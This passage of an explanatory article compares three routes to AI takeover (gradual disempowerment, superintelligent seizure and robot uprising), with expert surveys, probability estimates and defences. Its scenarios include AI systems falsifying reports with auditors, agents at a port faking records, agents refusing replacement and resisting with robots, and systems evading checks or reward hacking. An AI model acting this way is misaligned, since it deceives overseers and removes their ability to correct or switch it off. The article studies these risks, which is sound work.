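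One reply is that people would have no way to enforce the bargain. The law protects individuals who could never defend themselves against everyone else, but the people who uphold it need its protection too, and AI systems might not. Chimpanzees could not have written a law that kept humans out of their forests. The comparison with aristocrats also assumes that AI systems can benefit from power. If they have no experiences, people could be giving up their future to machines that cannot be better or worse off.

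Bales offers a reply that holds even if AI systems matter morally. It might be just for AI systems to have most of the influence in a society that already contained vast numbers of them, but that doesn't mean people should want this outcome while they are still deciding whether to create such systems.

### What each route implies for survival

In an automated economy, people would survive as long as they could afford food, housing and energy, whether with income from property or public payments. If they couldn't, they could die without anyone wanting them dead. Unlike an attack, a slide into absolute disempowerment would give people time to respond, but their influence would shrink the longer they waited.

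A takeover by a superintelligent system has the widest range of outcomes. Once the system no longer needed human workers, people's survival would depend on whether it cared about them or whether anyone could still deter it from letting them die.

A robot uprising would probably kill many people at the start. With today's machines, it would be very unlikely to kill everyone, because the robots would run out of power and survivors could still grow food. If robots also ran the mines, factories and power stations, they might be able to keep attacking.

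## Which route do researchers think most likely, and could one lead to another?

None of the main recent surveys includes a question on which of the three routes is most likely. In a 2021 survey with a similar question, safety researchers divided the risk almost evenly between a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system and two slower ways of losing control. The public warnings of 2026 are mostly about superintelligence, and hardly any concern robots that rise up by themselves. The routes are also hard to rank because one could help bring about another.

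### The routes side by side

| | Automated economy | Superintelligent system | Robot uprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Days to a few years | Hours or days of fighting, after years of military automation |
| AI systems involved | Millions, run by many companies and governments | One, or many copies working together | Thousands of armed machines or more, probably with shared software |
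| Does it require misaligned goals? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, or a fault with the same effect |
| Does it require physical force? | No | Not if enough people obey the system | Yes |
| Visible warning signs | People seldom overrule AI, and most taxes come from AI companies | AI research speeds up and agents evade checks, but a scheming system would hide its aims | Armies automate repairs and supplies as well as weapons |
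| Reversal fails once... | people cannot run essential services or enforce their rights without AI | the system can block any attempt to switch it off | the machines control their own energy, ammunition and spare parts |

The disputed entry reflects the disagreement between Kulveit and Davidson about whether competition alone could disempower everyone.

Some of these points of no return would be easier to see coming than others. An army knows which of its depots still have human staff, but a ministry may not notice when the last person who could do the work without AI retires.

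### What fast and slow takeovers assume

A fast takeover would leave people no time to respond, which would explain why they failed to stop it. It is harder to explain how a system with no money, weapons or legal authority could overpower everyone within weeks or months. The system would need extraordinary abilities, such as superhuman hacking or the skill to invent a decisive weapon.

A slow takeover requires much less ability from AI, because people hand over most of the power themselves. The hard part is explaining why they continue for years while things go wrong. In one of Paul Christiano's scenarios, an AI system that runs a factory conspires with the auditors to report excellent results for a quarter in which the factory earned nothing. People add more checks and carry on automating. This ends in a takeover only if competitive pressure is so strong that companies fear losing customers,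 and countries fear losing wars, if they stop first.

A slow takeover also depends on quick fixes working well enough to earn people's trust while missing faults that matter only once AI systems are powerful. If the fixes always worked, people would stay in control, and if they never did, AI would fail so often that companies would stop relying on it. OpenAI's incomplete fixes for reward hacking suggest that current AI may fall between these extremes.

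Small disasters could alert people to the danger, but they could also make it harder to respond. For example, AI advisers could mislead politicians so badly that the public stops trusting the institutions that would have to act.

A robot uprising would be fast once it began, but it depends on the same competitive pressure as a slow takeover. It would require armies to automate their supply lines despite the risk because they feared falling behind.

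### Three doctrines about the future of AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements into three groups. Two of its four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

- **Dominance:** whoever builds superintelligence first will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
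- **Extinction:** people will lose control of superintelligence, which will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- **Replacement:** AI will do some or nearly all of the work people do now, but states will survive, and people will still take part in the economy as owners and consumers.

Believers in the dominance doctrine and believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can control it. Only the extinction doctrine predicts an AI takeover, which could be either a sudden attack or a gradual handover of power.

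Gradual disempowerment is hard to assign to a single doctrine because it begins with the automation that the replacement doctrine predicts and ends in the loss of control that the extinction doctrine predicts. Some experts are also hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in connection with all three doctrines, and acknowledge that many experts hedge.

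The doctrines matter because governments may act on them. A government that believed in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme. If the rival expected only replacement, it would see those measures as needless provocation. If both raced to be first, they would have less time for safety work, which would make extinction more likely.

### What surveys have found

In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. As *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* explains, respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave:

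- 16 percent to a single system that becomes superintelligent and takes control
- 16 percent to many influence-seeking systems that people can no longer remove after a crisis
- 18 percent to systems that pursue measurable targets until people have gradually lost control
- 26 percent to war and misuse
- 25 percent to other causes.

Safety researchers at the time evidently had no clear favourite, though the two slower scenarios together got about twice the share that sudden superintelligence did. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT. It also can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who thought the risk was 1 percent could have given the same answers as someone who thought it was 90 percent.

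Experts also disagree about how many organisations will have the most advanced AI, which affects whether a single system could dominate. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46 percent expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop such AI in 2035. The other 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

Larger surveys have asked about overall risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half put the probability at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises how the survey framed the question. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers do not show how many respondents expected people to survive.

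The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because someone can believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

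People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. Before a 2026 summit on the subject, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Many of them probably chose this work because they already thought the risk was high. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

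Researchers outside that field are also concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though they could have reasons other than fear of a takeover.

### What individual researchers have said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning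 superintelligence, which suggests that a superintelligent system is the route that worries him, but he did not divide his estimate between routes. Fortune (2026) reported that his colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 much higher, at 70 to 80 percent, in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which some people could survive.

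The table compares these figures with others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the estimates by Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Amadori and colleagues give Hinton's time frame. The estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Who | Probability | Outcome | By when |
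|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values | 2100 |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date given |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Carlsmith | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
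| Superforecasters | 1% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |

Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Davidson's estimate in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, "10X less likely", is relative, so it cannot go in the table. It applies only to futures in which every human loses power even though alignment is solved. Duvenaud might well count rule by a small elite as doom too, so he and Davidson may disagree less than it seems from their figures.

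Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has recently warned about the risk without putting a number on it. He expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, people will permanently lose control of it and "most people could die". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

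### Why the estimates cannot be added or directly compared

Extinction can be far less likely than a takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25 percent. At that rate, a 10 percent chance of extinction from a takeover would imply a 40 percent chance of a takeover.

Time frames matter just as much. If the risk were 10 percent in every decade from now until 2100, the total would be:

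1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54

That is 54 percent, much closer to Duvenaud's estimate than 10 percent is, although his estimate covers a broader outcome. But the risk may not be constant. If nearly all the danger came in the first few years of superintelligence, the total by 2100 might be barely higher than the figure for the decade in which it arrived.

Adding the probabilities of different routes would count some futures twice. Suppose a forecaster gives gradual disempowerment a 20 percent chance and takeover by a superintelligent system a 15 percent chance, and both figures include the same 10 percent chance that one leads to the other. The chance that at least one of them happens is then 25 percent, not 35 percent.

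A fast takeover could also pre-empt a slow one. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that we should expect gradual disempowerment if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and that people would be unlikely to survive it for long. A forecaster could agree with him and still think gradual disempowerment is unlikely, because they think a superintelligent system would probably take control first.

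Finally, people mean different things by these numbers. Axios notes that researchers may use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as they would a warning about an aeroplane. Even one person's figures can vary: Amadori and colleagues list Hinton at 50 percent, based on a different interview. They also include Amodei in a list of estimates of extinction risk from losing control of superintelligence, although his figure of 10 to 25 percent covers deliberate misuse too.

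### How one route could lead to another

A takeover could start with ordinary automation. Suppose a port replaces its dispatchers with AI agents because rival ports have done so. Ten years later, nobody there can schedule ships without them, and the electricity grid and the tax office can't run without AI agents either. Switching the agents off would interrupt food deliveries within days, so ministers keep them running even after some agents falsify records.

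This dependence gives the agents access, because they need passwords, authority to make payments and permission to update software to do their work. Unlike the models in AISI's network test, a misaligned system at the port wouldn't have to break in.

Robots could then supply the force. Duvenaud expects that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict civil liberties to avoid collapse. Such a government might buy robots to police the protests, and its army might automate its depots to keep up with rival armies. AI agents would manage the robots and the depots. If ministers later tried to replace the agents, the agents could refuse and use the machines to resist.

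Every step has to happen for this chain to end in a takeover, and people could interrupt it at several points. But each step also makes the next one easier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a misaligned system has a 5 percent chance of taking over a country where people still run the grid and the army, and a 30 percent chance where AI runs both. If there is an even chance that the country automates them, the overall risk is:

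(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 17.5%

Automation would then have more than tripled the risk, even if no AI system sought power while it was happening.

The routes could also happen at almost the same time. In the "flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and each runs much of an industry. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second, society depends on the systems, whose factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The systems eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

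People could lose control to AI long before they go extinct. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought economic competition or AI's psychological hold over people might cause an irreversible loss of control in one to five years. He expected extinction to take 10 to 20 years. On that view, people could lose control while the economy was booming and nobody had been attacked.

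### Which defences work against which route

Alignment is the main defence against a superintelligent system that would otherwise seek power, and it would also make armed robots less likely to turn on their owners. Its value in an automated economy is less clear. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* says that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a truce, or they might compete to make threats that their governments could not take back.

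The co-author is unsure which is more likely and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Davidson is more optimistic, partly because the leading governments and companies would deal with one another repeatedly.

Good security makes it harder for AI systems to copy themselves, hide inside a company or hijack a fleet of robots, so it is most useful against a superintelligent system or a robot uprising. It would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies and governments would give AI systems access on purpose.

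Wider ownership of AI companies and compute could give people an income after their wages disappeared, and make it harder for a small elite to control the economy. But it would not protect people from a superintelligent system that ignored property rights, or from a drone attack.

Human decision rights would reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to cut off a city's electricity or change the law. They mainly protect people in an automated economy, but they could also keep dependence on AI from leading to a takeover by limiting what AI systems may do without approval. For these rights to work, organisations would have to keep enough trained staff to act when people overruled the AI. Duvenaud also suggests treating the principles that developers give their AI systems as seriously as a national constitution.

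Limits on autonomous weapons address a robot uprising most directly. Armies could require human approval for attacks and keep people in charge of fuel and ammunition. These limits would also deny a superintelligent system an easy source of force, though it could still try to persuade or pay people to fight for it.

Slower AI development would give people more time to put these defences in place. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. A slowdown would reduce the danger of a sudden loss of control, but people could still become more dependent on the AI they already had.
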